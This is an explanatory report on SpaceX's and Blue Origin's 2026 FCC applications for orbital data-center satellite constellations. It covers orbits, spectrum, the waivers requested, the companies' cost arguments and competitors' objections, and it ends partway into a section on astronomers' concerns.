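# SpaceX's and Blue Origin's FCC proposals for orbital data centers

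## What SpaceX and Blue Origin asked the FCC to approve

An orbital data center is a satellite, or a linked group of satellites, built mainly to run computer chips rather than to relay signals or take pictures. Solar panels power the chips, radiators shed their heat into space, and laser links carry the results to other satellites, which send them to the ground. Few have flown. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Starcloud, a startup in Redmond, Washington, launched one in the fall of 2025 with a single Nvidia H100 (a widely used AI chip) and ran a version of Google's Gemini model on it.

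In early 2026, two American rocket companies asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the U.S. agency that licenses satellites' use of radio spectrum, to let them launch data center satellites. SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, which already runs the Starlink internet constellation, asked for up to 1,000,000. Blue Origin, which Jeff Bezos founded, asked for up to 51,600 and calls its system Project Sunrise. On November 25, 2026, the FCC granted most of SpaceX's request, for a constellation now called Starmind, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026).

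Both numbers are upper limits, so a company with a license for a million satellites could launch only ten thousand. Neither company commits in its application to a launch date, a price or a type of chip.

### The orbits and the license

All the satellites would fly in low Earth orbit, up to about 2,000 km above the ground, where one lap takes roughly an hour and a half to two hours. In an ordinary low orbit, a satellite can spend a third of each lap in the Earth's shadow, where its solar panels generate no power. This is a bigger problem for a data center than for a communications satellite, because the data center's owner wants to keep expensive chips busy around the clock.

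Sun-synchronous orbits avoid much of this. They run nearly over the poles, and their plane keeps a fixed angle to the Sun through the year. This is possible because the Earth bulges at the equator, and the bulge's extra pull slowly rotates the plane of a tilted orbit. If the inclination (the orbit's tilt to the equator) is a little over 90 degrees, the plane rotates about one degree a day, which matches the Earth's motion around the Sun. The bulge pulls more weakly on higher orbits, so they need more tilt, about 97 degrees at 500 km and about 104 at 1,800 km.

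A sun-synchronous orbit is not sunny by definition. One that crosses the equator at noon and midnight dips into shadow on every lap. The orbit that matters most here is the dawn-dusk orbit, a sun-synchronous orbit that follows the line between day and night, so that the satellite is in sunlight nearly all the time. Google chose it for Project Suncatcher, its own plan for AI chips in space, which it announced in November 2025, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*

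Every satellite needs a way to report its condition, show its location and receive commands from the ground, functions known as telemetry, tracking and command. An American company that does this by radio needs an FCC license, and the agency's Space Bureau handles the applications. The Bureau's legal authority comes from licensing the radio transmitter, but FCC rules also require applicants to explain how they will avoid collisions and dispose of dead satellites, so in practice the Bureau reviews the whole constellation. The Federal Aviation Administration handles rocket launches separately.

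### SpaceX's application

SpaceX filed its application on January 30, 2026, under file number SAT-LOA-20260108-00016, and the FCC's Space Bureau opened it for public comment five days later. According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), the system would have up to one million satellites at altitudes from 500 to 2,000 km, some in sun-synchronous orbits and others in orbits tilted 30 degrees to the equator. SpaceX described the system as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". The Kardashev scale, which dates from 1964, ranks civilizations by the energy they use, and a type II civilization harnesses the entire output of its star.

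SpaceX chose these orbits to maximize the satellites' time in sunlight, according to isstracker.pl's *SpaceX files plans for million-satellite orbital data center constellation*. That reason fits a dawn-dusk orbit better than one inclined at 30 degrees, where a satellite passes through the Earth's shadow on nearly every lap.

SpaceX planned to place the satellites in altitude layers no more than 50 km thick and to vary the hardware from layer to layer, according to its *Technical Information to Supplement Schedule S*. The data-center satellites would exchange data with each other and with both generations of Starlink satellites over optical inter-satellite links, which are laser connections that use no radio spectrum. The Starlink satellites would then relay the traffic to ground stations that the FCC has already authorized.

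SpaceX asked to use two parts of the Ka-band (around 18 to 30 GHz), with 18.8–19.3 GHz for transmissions from space to Earth and 28.6–29.1 GHz for transmissions from Earth to space. The FCC's notice gives 18.3 GHz as the lower edge of the first range, apparently by mistake. SpaceX requested both ranges on a "non-interference, unprotected" basis, which means its satellites must not interfere with other licensed users and it has no right to protection from interference by those users.

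FCC staff asked how the Ka-band links would work and how many satellites would transmit at once. In a letter of May 29, SpaceX (2026) replied that the links were "cold backup only", for the rare cases when a satellite's lasers fail, and that normally no satellites would be transmitting over them. Beyond housekeeping, it reserved one other use for the links, which is that a satellite on its way to disposal might send down its last AI results. The license for a million satellites therefore depends on a radio that SpaceX hopes hardly ever to use, and nearly all of its legal argument follows from this.

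On March 16, SpaceX answered its critics and gave a first indication of where the satellites would go. The table comes from that response, *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026). SpaceX uses "orbital shell" to mean a set of satellites that share an altitude and an inclination, and "plane" to mean a single ring of satellites within a shell.

| Altitude (km) | Inclination (degrees) | Shells | Planes per shell | Satellites per plane | Satellites in group |
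|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 686–718 | 29.32–30.5 | 25 | 30 | 333 | 249,750 |
| 707–744 | 97.13–98.22 | 22 | 1 | 11,131 | 244,882 |
| 946–978 | 29.36–30.5 | 25 | 30 | 333 | 249,750 |
| 967–1,002 | 99.36–99.45 | 22 | 1 | 11,539 | 253,858 |
| **Total** | | | | | **998,240** |

The shells within each group are one to two kilometers apart. In the 30-degree groups, each shell has 30 rings of 333 satellites. Each sun-synchronous shell has a single ring of more than 11,000 satellites. At an altitude of about 725 km, a ring is some 44,600 km long, so its satellites are roughly 4 km apart. Using one ring per shell would make sense if SpaceX means to keep all of these satellites on the day-night line, which has room for little more than one ring at any given altitude. The whole layout lies below 1,002 km, so the upper half of the range SpaceX had requested stays empty.

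SpaceX replaced this layout after about ten weeks. FCC staff had asked whether it was the configuration SpaceX wanted authorized, and in the May letter SpaceX answered that it was "only representative". The company supplied a new layout with six groups. Two were new and low, at 550–568 km and 565–585 km, with just under 100,000 satellites each, and the dense sun-synchronous rings higher up became two planes per shell. The six groups' maximums add up to 1,198,120 satellites, but the total for the system stays at 1,000,000. In effect, SpaceX was asking for room to decide later which shells to fill. It said it would start below 600 km, where the shells hold at most a fifth of the million.

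### The rules SpaceX wanted waived

SpaceX also asked the FCC to waive several of its ordinary rules for constellations. The FCC can waive a rule for "good cause", which in practice means that an exception would serve the public better than the rule and would not defeat the rule's purpose.

SpaceX asked the FCC to waive its processing round. When a company applies for a low-orbit constellation, the FCC normally sets a cut-off date, gathers competing applications for the same frequencies until then, and considers them together, so that the first company to file can't keep others out of the band. In *Waiver Requests* (2026), SpaceX argued that it could not exclude anyone because it claimed no protection from interference and promised to cause none, so waiting for a round would delay the service and gain nothing. It could also cite precedent, since the FCC had skipped the round for Iridium's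 satellites in 2016 and for others before that. SpaceX's interference argument is a good one as far as spectrum is concerned, because a user with no rights against its neighbors takes up little of a band.

A bigger issue is the FCC's milestones, the dates by which a licensee must have launched a stated share of its satellites. An operator has six years from the license to launch half of its constellation and nine years to launch all of it. One that falls short is normally limited to the satellites it has already launched. For a million satellites, the first milestone would require launching 500,000 in six years, or about 230 a day. SpaceX took roughly seven years to reach 10,000 operating Starlinks, an average of about four a day, and those satellites are a good deal smaller. No launch rate yet achieved would let SpaceX meet the milestones for the full million.

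The milestones come with a surety bond, which the licensee forfeits if it fails to deploy. The bond rises from $1 million to $5 million, a trivial sum for SpaceX at no more than $5 per satellite.

SpaceX gave the same reason for waiving the milestone and bond requirements. The FCC created them to stop "warehousing", the practice of holding idle spectrum to keep rivals out, and SpaceX argued that a company claiming no priority in a band has no spectrum to warehouse. It also pointed out that in October 2025 the FCC had proposed exempting constellations licensed outside a processing round from both requirements, though this was still only a proposal when SpaceX cited it.

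SpaceX's argument covers only radio frequencies, so it does not answer an objection from Amazon, which is building a rival internet constellation, that a system this large could crowd others out of orbit. SpaceX replied that it had never sought exclusive use of any altitude. Its reasons for skipping the processing round and the milestones can both be true, but they are in some tension, because a company confident in its pace has less reason to worry about deadlines. SpaceX justified skipping the round by telling the FCC that it launches so quickly that the benefits were "foreseeable rather than speculative", and justified skipping the milestones by saying that rigid deadlines "would stifle iteration".

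Amazon is subject to the milestone rule, which required it to have half of its 3,236 licensed satellites in orbit by the end of July 2026. By SpaceX's count in March, Amazon had launched only 180. In June the FCC waived the deadline but attached conditions to Amazon's spectrum priority, according to Jewett (2026), in *FCC Gives Amazon Leo 50% Deployment Waiver, With Conditions on Spectrum Priority*. SpaceX's data-center system claims no such priority, so the FCC could not attach the same kind of condition to a waiver for it.

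SpaceX asked for two further exceptions. The first is a formality, needed because the FCC's standard technical form, Schedule S, allows only one fixed channel plan per beam and SpaceX wanted to vary its channels. SpaceX added the second, more substantive request in the May letter. Under the FCC's five-year rule, satellites that end their missions below 2,000 km must leave orbit within five years. SpaceX asked to send some satellites from above 600 km into higher disposal orbits, or into orbit around the Sun, rather than bring them down to burn up.

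### Blue Origin's application

Blue Origin filed on March 19, 2026, seven weeks after SpaceX, under file number SAT-LOA-20260310-00118. In its *Application* (2026), the company asked for up to 51,600 satellites in sun-synchronous orbits between 500 and 1,800 km, with about 300 to 1,000 in each plane, which works out to about 52 to 172 planes. The planes would be 5 to 10 km apart in altitude, according to SpaceNews' *Blue Origin joins the orbital data center race*. This arrangement is much looser than SpaceX's, whose sun-synchronous rings held more than ten times as many satellites in March.

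Blue Origin's proposal was also more modest in tone than SpaceX's. Blue Origin described its satellites as "a complement to terrestrial infrastructure" and did not mention the Kardashev scale, which SpaceX had invoked.

Data would travel by laser to TeraWave, Blue Origin's planned broadband constellation, and from there to the ground. SpaceNews' *Blue Origins surprise TeraWave constellation jolts LEO broadband race* reported that the plan is for 5,280 satellites in low orbit, linked by laser to 128 more in medium orbit. When Blue Origin announced TeraWave in January, it expected to start launching in the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Via Satellite (2026). Probably the largest practical difference between the two applications is that SpaceX proposed to connect its data centers through a network with more than 10,000 working satellites, while TeraWave has none. Blue Origin wrote that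 traffic could also use "other mesh backhaul networks", which it did not name.

Blue Origin requested the same two slices of the Ka-band as SpaceX, on the same non-interference, unprotected terms. It was less clear about when the radios would be on. It wrote that there was "no planned use of radio frequency transmissions under nominal operating conditions", but a page later it wrote that the spectrum would support tracking and command "during routine nominal operations". The second phrase may mean occasional support, but SpaceX had to answer the FCC's questions on this point.

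Blue Origin's main waiver requests closely match SpaceX's. It asked to be exempt from the processing round, milestones and bond, arguing that it would claim no priority and preclude nobody, and it relied on the same October 2025 proposal. It added that moving computing off the Earth sooner would ease pressure on land, water and power grids. Without the milestone waiver, it would have to launch 25,800 satellites in six years, or about twelve a day. That is far fewer than SpaceX's 230 a day, but still a very high rate for a company whose large rocket, New Glenn, had flown twice by January 2026.

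Unlike SpaceX in its January filing, Blue Origin asked for an exception to the FCC rule that lets the agency send back applications lacking required information. It explained that its satellite design was "currently being matured" and said it would revise its plan for limiting orbital debris as the design settled. It made a similar request about Schedule S, offering sample orbits instead of a full list.

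The Space Bureau still accepted the application for filing on April 17 (FCC, *Applications Accepted for Filing*, 2026), which means only that it is fit for review. NASA had filed an objection by May 5, according to SatNews' *NASA Objects to Blue Origin's "Project Sunrise"* (2026), and the American Astronomical Society (2026) asked the FCC on May 19 to deny the application outright. The FCC appears not to have ruled on it by early December 2026.

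### The other American applicants

At least three startups have also filed for data-center constellations. Press coverage often gives the range of proposals as 20,000 to a million satellites, and the low end is Cowboy Space's Stampede system. The company wants to put "the silicon next to the sunlight", according to its filing, quoted in Via Satellite's *Cowboy Space Files for 20,000-Satellite Constellation for Data Center Services* (2026).

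| Applicant | System | Satellites sought (up to) | Altitude (km) | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Starmind | 1,000,000 | 500–2,000 | Filed January 30 |
| Orbital | – | 100,000 | – | Filed June 24 |
| Starcloud | – | 88,000 | 600–850 | Accepted March 13 |
| Blue Origin | Project Sunrise | 51,600 | 500–1,800 | Filed March 19 |
| Cowboy Space | Stampede | 20,000 | Low Earth orbit | Reported May 15 |

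Starcloud's total and date come from isstracker.pl's *Starcloud files plans for 88,000-satellite constellation*, and its altitudes come from Newswav's *This Startup's 88,000 Satellite Network Will Create the Largest Space-Based Data Center*. Together the five companies have asked for about 1.26 million satellites, four in five of them for SpaceX.

A small company can request a very large constellation. Orbital, based in Los Angeles, was five months old and had raised $5 million, or $50 per proposed satellite, when Broadband Breakfast published *Orbital Seeks FCC Approval for 100,000 Satellite Data Center Constellation* (2026). Orbital said the full constellation would deliver about 10 gigawatts of computing.

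Cowboy Space followed with a similar waiver request, isstracker.pl's *Cowboy files plans for up to 20,000 orbital data centers* reported. It asked for relief from the six-year and nine-year deadlines on the ground that its satellites would rely mainly on lasers.

### What the filings leave out, and why the numbers are so high

The applications contain little information about what an orbital data center is made of. SpaceX gave the FCC antenna gains, channel widths and several pages on debris, but no satellite mass, number or type of chips, cost or launch schedule. It disclosed the mass in May, only because FCC staff had told it that required debris information was missing. In its reply, SpaceX put each satellite at 3,000 kg. A million satellites of that mass would weigh three million metric tons. SpaceX also supplied a detailed collision analysis for the shells below 600 km. For the remaining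 shells, which hold most of the constellation, it asked the FCC to approve the satellites first and accept the analysis later, before launch.

SpaceX has disclosed a little more outside the docket. Its undated web page *Starmind* describes a satellite with a 70-meter wingspan that can use chips from any supplier, and a factory in Bastrop, Texas, that could begin producing thousands of the satellites "as soon as late 2027". Blue Origin has disclosed less, apart from the laser links and at least three antenna variations.

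These details are missing partly because the FCC does not require them. The agency licenses transmitters and reviews debris plans, and it does not ask applicants what a chip costs or when a satellite will pay for itself. However, both companies made claims about cheap and efficient computing to show that a grant would serve the public, and the applications do not include the information needed to check those claims.

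Satellite operators often request more satellites than they launch, which helps explain the size of these requests. SpaceX has sought about 42,000 Starlink satellites and has about 11,000 in orbit. It requested nearly 30,000 of the 42,000 in a single 2020 application for its second generation. The FCC approved 7,500 of those in 2022 and another 7,500 on January 9, 2026, for a total of 15,000 (FCC, 2026). It put off a decision on the remaining 14,988, which would fly above 600 km (SatNews, 2026).

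An applicant that has watched this happen has good reason to request a large number of satellites at the start. Requesting more takes almost no extra effort, while adding satellites later requires a new application, another round of objections and possibly years of waiting. A large request also keeps options open while engineers are still choosing altitudes and designs. SpaceX was plainly doing this in May, when it listed room for 1.2 million satellites under a cap of one million. In an ordinary broadband filing, a large request can also secure a better place in line for spectrum, but the data-center applicants gave up that advantage when they agreed to operate without protection.

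The Starlink ratio, about one satellite in orbit for every four sought, does not predict how much of Starmind SpaceX will launch. SpaceX is still launching Starlinks, so the ratio keeps changing, and an orbital data center that made money might be worth replicating many times. The FCC's milestone rule normally discourages inflated requests by reducing a license to the satellites its holder has launched. SpaceX, Blue Origin and Cowboy Space all asked the FCC to waive it.

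## The case the companies make for computing in orbit

An FCC applicant has to show that a license would serve the public, so SpaceX and Blue Origin used their filings to argue for orbital computing as well as to request radio frequencies. They start from similar premises. AI needs more electricity than power grids can supply in time, while sunlight in orbit is nearly constant and free. Satellites also need no land, grid connection, or water for cooling. The companies conclude that once reusable rockets make launches cheap, orbit will be the cheapest and cleanest place to add computing.

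### Power, sunlight and heat

SpaceX makes the argument most fully in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock offering. SpaceX wrote that U.S. electricity generation grew by only 0.1% a year from 2008 to 2023, and by less than 3% a year from 2023 to 2025, about half China's rate. Blue Origin told the FCC that demand for data centers was "already encountering severe roadblocks" on the ground.

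Musk made a stronger claim on February 2, 2026, when he announced that SpaceX had bought his AI company, xAI. According to Telecompetitor, he wrote that Earth could not meet AI's demand for electricity, even in the near term, "without imposing hardship on communities and the environment". Fortune (2026) left out that ending, and without it the sentence means that Earth could not meet the demand at all.

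Philip Johnston, who runs the startup Starcloud, said in McKinsey's *The case for data centers in space* that the main constraint was building new energy supply fast enough, since even a simple solar farm can wait years for permits.

SpaceX claims that a solar array in space generates more than five times as much energy per unit area as one on the ground. Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1,360 watts to each square meter facing the Sun, and it does so nearly continuously in a dawn-dusk orbit. Noon sunlight on the ground delivers about 1,000 watts per square meter in good conditions, but night, clouds and low sun reduce the yearly average to perhaps 200 to 250 watts in a sunny place. The resulting ratio is between five and seven, which is consistent with SpaceX's claim. Johnston's figure is about eight, which would fit a cloudier site.

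At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Musk called solar power in space "10 times cheaper than terrestrial solar" because "you don't need any batteries", The Next Web reported. The energy ratio alone does not establish this price difference, because the price of solar power in orbit includes the cost of launching the panels.

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Many data centers on the ground get rid of it by evaporating water. A satellite has no air or water around it to carry heat away, so it has to use large panels to radiate it into space as infrared light. SpaceX counts this as an advantage because it saves water. At Davos, Musk treated cooling as a solved problem because the operator can simply point a radiator away from the Sun, toward a sky three degrees above absolute zero.

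The companies also expect to avoid the delays and costs of building on land. Forethought describes how a power shortage might lead a developer to orbit: a company tired of waiting for a grid connection can generate its own power, and once off the grid, it can look for the best place to do so. SpaceX argues that skipping the wait would put the newest chips to work sooner. Its prospectus gives about two years as the industry benchmark for opening a 100-megawatt data center on a new site. SpaceX's own record on land is much faster. It brought the first cluster of Colossus, the data center it acquired with xAI, online in 122 days by reusing a factory shell, and the first cluster of Colossus II in 91.

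Both companies expect very low running costs because sunlight is free. In his announcement, Musk promised satellites with no ongoing operational or maintenance needs. SpaceX plans to test chips heavily before launch to catch those that would fail early. When a chip fails later, it plans to shift the work to other satellites rather than repair the chip in orbit.

### The launch arithmetic

These arguments don't account for launch costs, which SpaceX plans to lower with Starship, its fully reusable heavy rocket. By June 2026, Starship had made 12 test flights, and SpaceX expected it to start delivering payloads to orbit in the second half of that year. According to the prospectus, reaching orbit historically cost an average of $18,500 per kilogram, and the first Falcon 9 cut that to about $2,700 in 2010. SpaceX wants Starship to cut the cost by at least 99% from the historical average, to $185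 per kilogram or less.

Musk calculated in his February announcement that launching a million tons of satellites a year would add 100 gigawatts of AI computing capacity annually, if each ton provided 100 kilowatts. Colossus and Colossus II together provide about one gigawatt. SatNow's *SpaceX Officially Announced the Acquisition of Elon Musk's Startup xAI* includes most of the announcement.

A satellite with the 3,000 kg mass that SpaceX gave the FCC in May would supply about 300 kilowatts if it met the target, and a million of them would supply about 300 gigawatts. SpaceX would need to launch about 333,000 satellites a year to add 100 gigawatts annually.

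A million tons is about 135 times the total mass SpaceX had launched by March 2026. The current version of Starship is designed to carry 100 tons, so meeting the target would take 10,000 flights a year, or slightly more than one an hour. Musk envisions hourly flights carrying 200 tons each, which would exceed the target by about 75%.

This part of the argument relies on cheap launches to make orbital data centers affordable, and on the data centers to provide the volume of flights that makes launches cheap. Musk says this himself, and points out that the need to launch thousands of Starlink satellites forced SpaceX to improve Falcon in the same way. This mutual dependence doesn't make the argument fallacious, but it means that the rocket and its main cargo have to succeed together.

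### A strong claim and a modest one

SpaceX claims that data centers in orbit will be better than those on the ground. Its application called the system "the most efficient way to meet the accelerating demand for AI computing power", according to Forrester's *SpaceX’s Million‑Satellite Ambition*. In its March response to critics, SpaceX expanded this to "the most cost-effective, energy-efficient, and ecologically sustainable way" to build computing infrastructure.

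At Davos in January, Musk predicted that space would be the cheapest place to put AI "within two years, maybe three at the latest", according to *SpaceX seeks FCC nod to build data center constellation in space* (Pashankar and Grush, 2026). He also predicted that within five years there would be more AI capacity in orbit than on Earth. On February 2, he repeated the cost prediction on SpaceX's website, estimating "2 to 3 years" (Fortune, 2026). Both estimates imply that orbit would become the cheapest option between early 2028 and early 2029. That announcement included no cost figures to support the estimate.

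SpaceX was more careful in the prospectus. It expects to begin deploying AI satellites "as early as 2028" and believes that orbital data centers can "eventually" cost less than those on the ground. It also warns that the project "may not achieve commercial viability". Companies routinely include such warnings because investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, so the wording is only weak evidence that SpaceX has doubts. The dates are more informative, because even if deployment begins in 2028, Musk's prediction leaves about a year at most for orbit to become the cheapest place for AI.

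The prospectus also describes a narrower range of work for the satellites than Musk's announcement did. SpaceX's main example is inference, which means running a finished AI model to answer users' requests. The announcement also covered training, the process of building a model.

Blue Origin makes a more modest claim than SpaceX. It calls orbital data centers a "complement" to those on the ground and "a new compute tier" that would free ground facilities for work that can't be done in space. It sets no date and does not predict that most computing will move to orbit.

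Blue Origin's claim about price is bolder than the word "complement" suggests. In the same application, it promises that orbital data centers will "fundamentally lower the marginal cost of compute capacity", meaning the cost of adding one more unit of computing, compared with alternatives on the ground. It credits this partly to its New Glenn rocket, which it says can carry 70 metric tons to orbit. So both companies tell the FCC that computing in orbit will be cheap, and they disagree mainly about how much computing will move there and how soon.

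### Who else makes the case

Google is the best-known company without its own rocket business to take up the idea. It announced Project Suncatcher, which would use its own AI chips, nearly three months before SpaceX filed its application. Via Satellite's *Are Orbital Data Centers the Next Frontier of AI Infrastructure?* (2026) describes Google as "exploring" the idea, a much more tentative step than SpaceX's application for a million satellites.

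Starcloud emphasizes the environment more. In *How data centres in space sustainably enable the AI revolution*, it argues that moving the most energy-hungry and water-hungry parts of AI off the planet would turn a threat into an opportunity to cut carbon emissions. SpaceX made a similar promise in its application, citing "cutting emissions, minimizing land disruption" and reducing the environmental costs of expanding the grid, according to E&E News' *Musk wants to build 1M data centers in space*. The two companies' claims are not fully independent, because SpaceX's prospectus lists an essay Johnston wrote for the World Economic Forum, with the same title as Starcloud's, as a source of industry data.

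The University of Virginia's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026) adds that computers in orbit would be physically separate from those on the ground, which could be valuable for sensitive national security work.

FCC chairman Brendan Carr also supports the argument. When the agency approved Starmind, he said the decision "opens a bold new frontier" for the computing infrastructure behind "America's leadership and growth", according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up*. He spoke about national leadership and did not repeat Musk's prediction that orbit would soon be the cheapest option.

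### The Kardashev passage and the long term

SpaceX's aims go well beyond data centers. The Kardashev passage in its application presents the million satellites as a first step toward using the Sun's entire power output. At 300 gigawatts, the whole constellation would use less than one part in a quadrillion of that output.

In his announcement, Musk says he sees a path to eventually launching a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of AI capacity a year from Earth. After that, factories on the Moon would build satellites from lunar materials, and an electromagnetic launcher would send 500 to 1,000 terawatts' worth of them into deep space each year. He expects data centers in orbit to help pay for bases on the Moon and a civilization on Mars.

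Musk's long-term argument is separate from the prediction about cost. He wrote that moving to space was "obviously the only way to scale" AI in the long run, Fortune reported. The Earth catches only a tiny fraction of the Sun's light, so if AI's energy use kept growing without limit, AI would eventually have to move off the planet. That would be true whatever a satellite costs in 2028, and it doesn't show when the move should start.

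In the prospectus, SpaceX treats the two arguments as one. It writes that the Sun "contains approximately 99.8% of the solar system's energy" and is therefore the only scalable answer to energy limits on Earth. (Astronomers usually give that percentage for the Sun's share of the solar system's mass.) But solar panels in a desert also use the Sun's energy. For any amount of energy that could also be supplied on the ground, the case for orbit depends on the fivefold advantage per panel and the cost of obtaining it.

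### The money behind the argument

SpaceX bought xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X, three days after filing its FCC application. The deal reportedly valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, and Musk called orbital data centers one of its most important benefits. His announcement reused the application's language about the Kardashev scale. According to the prospectus, the AI side of the business, which includes X, had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion and made $12.7 billion in capital investments. Starlink and SpaceX's other connectivity services had an operating profit of $4.4 billion that year. Orbital data centers would tie these businesses together by meeting xAI's need for computing power and Starship's need for cargo.

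SpaceX sold shares to the public in June, raising $75 billion, according to Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure*. In its prospectus, the company estimated its total potential market at $28.5 trillion a year, including $26.5 trillion from AI. An investor who accepts the case for orbital computing has a reason to value SpaceX as an AI company with an advantage that rivals can't easily copy. Such a company would be worth far more than a launch company.

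SpaceX already sells computing on the ground. In May, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at the two Colossus sites. That is $15 billion a year, compared with SpaceX's total 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after the first three months. The deal is evidence that SpaceX can find a large customer for computing, but not that the customer would pay for computing in orbit.

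Blue Origin has a similar interest, since Project Sunrise would give New Glenn thousands of satellites to launch. SpaceX's interest may help explain why Musk was making the strong claim, with a near date, in the months before a stock offering, though neither company's interest makes the argument wrong.

### Which premises matter most

Musk's prediction about cost could hold even if power, water and land for data centers were plentiful on the ground, because customers would still want orbital computing if it were cheaper. The chips have to be bought either way, so the prediction requires large savings on power, cooling and buildings, enough to exceed the added cost of building satellites, launching them and losing chips that nobody can repair. That requires very cheap launches, satellites that pack a lot of computing (with its solar panels and radiators) into each ton, and chips that last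 long enough to justify the cost of launching them.

The power shortage matters much more to Blue Origin's claim that orbit would be a useful addition. A developer who can't get electricity on the ground for several years might pay extra for computing in orbit, so launches would need to be affordable but not extremely cheap. If grids caught up with demand, the market would shrink to customers with a special reason to be in space, such as the national security users that the University of Virginia has in mind. Blue Origin's promise of lower prices, however, depends on nearly all the same conditions as Musk's prediction.

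Whether computing in orbit would be better for the environment is a separate question from whether it would be cheaper. The environmental claim depends on whether the satellites would replace any ground facilities, and whether building, launching and disposing of the satellites would do less harm than those facilities. Blue Origin tells the FCC both that Project Sunrise would "expand total industry capacity" and that it would reduce demand on land, water and electrical grids. Both can be true only if some of the computing done in orbit would otherwise have been done on the ground.

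## The case their opponents make

SpaceX's application drew well over a thousand public comments, according to DarkSky International, Environment America and PEER's *Petition to Initiate Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement on Orbital Data Center Applications* (2026). Some objectors filed petitions to deny, which are formal requests that the FCC refuse an application. Others asked only for conditions or more information. Some of their arguments conflict. Several critics doubt that SpaceX will build the constellation, while astronomers worry about what will happen if it does.

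### Amazon's petition

Amazon Leo (2026), Amazon's satellite internet business, made the fullest objection of any competitor in a petition to the FCC on March 6. It asked the FCC to dismiss SpaceX's application as incomplete, which would leave SpaceX free to file again with a fuller plan. If the FCC considered the application anyway, Amazon wanted it to demand the missing details and study how a million satellites would affect competition and safety.

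Amazon called SpaceX's application "a lofty ambition rather than a real plan". SpaceX had given radio and orbital details for only three sample satellites, or 0.0003% of the system. It had not stated how many satellites would fly in each orbit, and it disclosed about their size only that the smallest dimension would exceed 10 cm. SpaceX blamed some of the gaps on the limits of the FCC's form, but Amazon pointed out that SpaceX had attached supplementary files to earlier Starlink applications. The complaint had merit, because FCC staff later asked SpaceX for some of the same information.

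Amazon also quoted SpaceX's statements to oppose its request. On January 20, ten days before it asked the FCC to waive the bond and milestones, SpaceX had told the agency in a separate proceeding that bonds should be high enough "to deter speculative applications" and that the FCC should enforce milestones strictly.

Amazon's other main complaint was about crowding. It argued that because SpaceX had asked for nearly every altitude in low orbit, later operators would have to coordinate with it, making SpaceX "the de facto gatekeeper to space". It also warned that a "wall" of satellites would mean fewer launch openings and more last-minute cancellations, for SpaceX as well as everyone else. Before a launch, engineers check that the rocket's path will not pass too close to anything in orbit, so every added satellite rules out some launch times. SpaceX called the wall "absurd" and replied that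 it had launched more than 10,000 Starlinks without a significant constraint on its launch windows, though the proposed constellation would be about 100 times as large.

### Can a plan be both unlikely and anticompetitive?

Amazon had calculated that the constellation would take centuries to deploy at the world's 2025 launch rate. SpaceX replied that Amazon had contradicted itself, because a system so unlikely to exist could not also be anticompetitive.

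Logically, this reply mostly fails. Amazon presented its two claims as alternatives, as lawyers often do, so it didn't need both to be true. The plan can also cause one kind of harm while the satellites stay on the ground. The FCC's definition of warehousing covers orbits as well as spectrum, and Amazon feared that other operators would have to plan around "a constellation that may never exist". SpaceX could also crowd its rivals with far fewer than a million satellites. Launching only 50,000, or 5% of the total, would give it more than three times the number of active satellites in low orbit in early 2026.

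SpaceX has the stronger case on the facts. Under the FCC's definition, a company that warehouses holds "preemptive rights", and SpaceX asked for none. Amazon did not identify a rule that would make a later operator give way to satellites SpaceX had not launched. The burden it described is practical, because a company designing a constellation or insuring a launch would have to guess how much of its plan SpaceX will carry out. That could raise costs, but Amazon did not estimate by how much.

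SpaceX correctly identified one contradiction in its opponents' case. The satellites can form a wall only if SpaceX launches them, so if the FCC believed Amazon's estimate that this would take centuries, it had less reason to worry about the wall.

### Radio interference and commercial rivalry

Viasat, which runs internet satellites in geostationary orbit, far above the altitudes SpaceX wants, also petitioned for denial. By SpaceX's account, Viasat argued that the system would crowd low orbit and cause interference in the Ka-band, and assumed that all the satellites would transmit continuously. WISPA, a trade group for wireless internet providers, and Cambium Networks feared interference with microwave links on the ground that use the same frequencies. SpaceX answered that it would meet the FCC's power limits, which exist to protect such links, but Cambium worried about the combined signal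 from many satellites. SpaceX also pointed out that its application described the radios as a backup that it would normally leave off. If SpaceX keeps to that, these objections have little force.

Amazon and Viasat have commercial reasons to slow SpaceX down. Amazon competes with Starlink for customers and subsidies. Under a federal rural broadband program, SpaceX stands to receive more than $636 million and Amazon $322 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Carr Not Receptive to Amazon’s Petition to Deny SpaceX Application*. Amazon also rents out computing from data centers on the ground through Amazon Web Services, which would face a new competitor if orbital data centers worked.

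SpaceX uses the same tactics. It opposed Amazon's request for more time to deploy its satellites, according to *The FCC just gave Amazon a pass on its Kuiper deadline* (Space Daily, 2026). In its March response, it urged the FCC to cancel Viasat's licenses, accusing Viasat of using part of the Ka-band without authorization for over seven years. *SpaceX Petitions FCC to Block Viasat Satellite Authorization Over Starlink Interference Concerns* (donmcgee, 2026) reports that on August 31 SpaceX asked the agency to block or restrict a new Viasat satellite deployment.

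FCC chairman Brendan Carr criticized Amazon on March 11, before SpaceX had filed its response. He wrote on X that Amazon should focus on its own deployment, which would fall "roughly 1,000 satellites short" of its July milestone. Amazon then had 212 satellites in orbit, according to Via Satellite (2026). Carr did not address in that post whether SpaceX's application was complete, which the FCC still had to decide.

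### Astronomers and environmental groups

Astronomers and environmental groups, who have no rival constellation to protect, argue that SpaceX's system would harm people who gain nothing from it. Economists call such harm an externality. SpaceX's customers would not pay for a spoiled telescope image, so the price of computing in orbit would be lower than its full cost to society.

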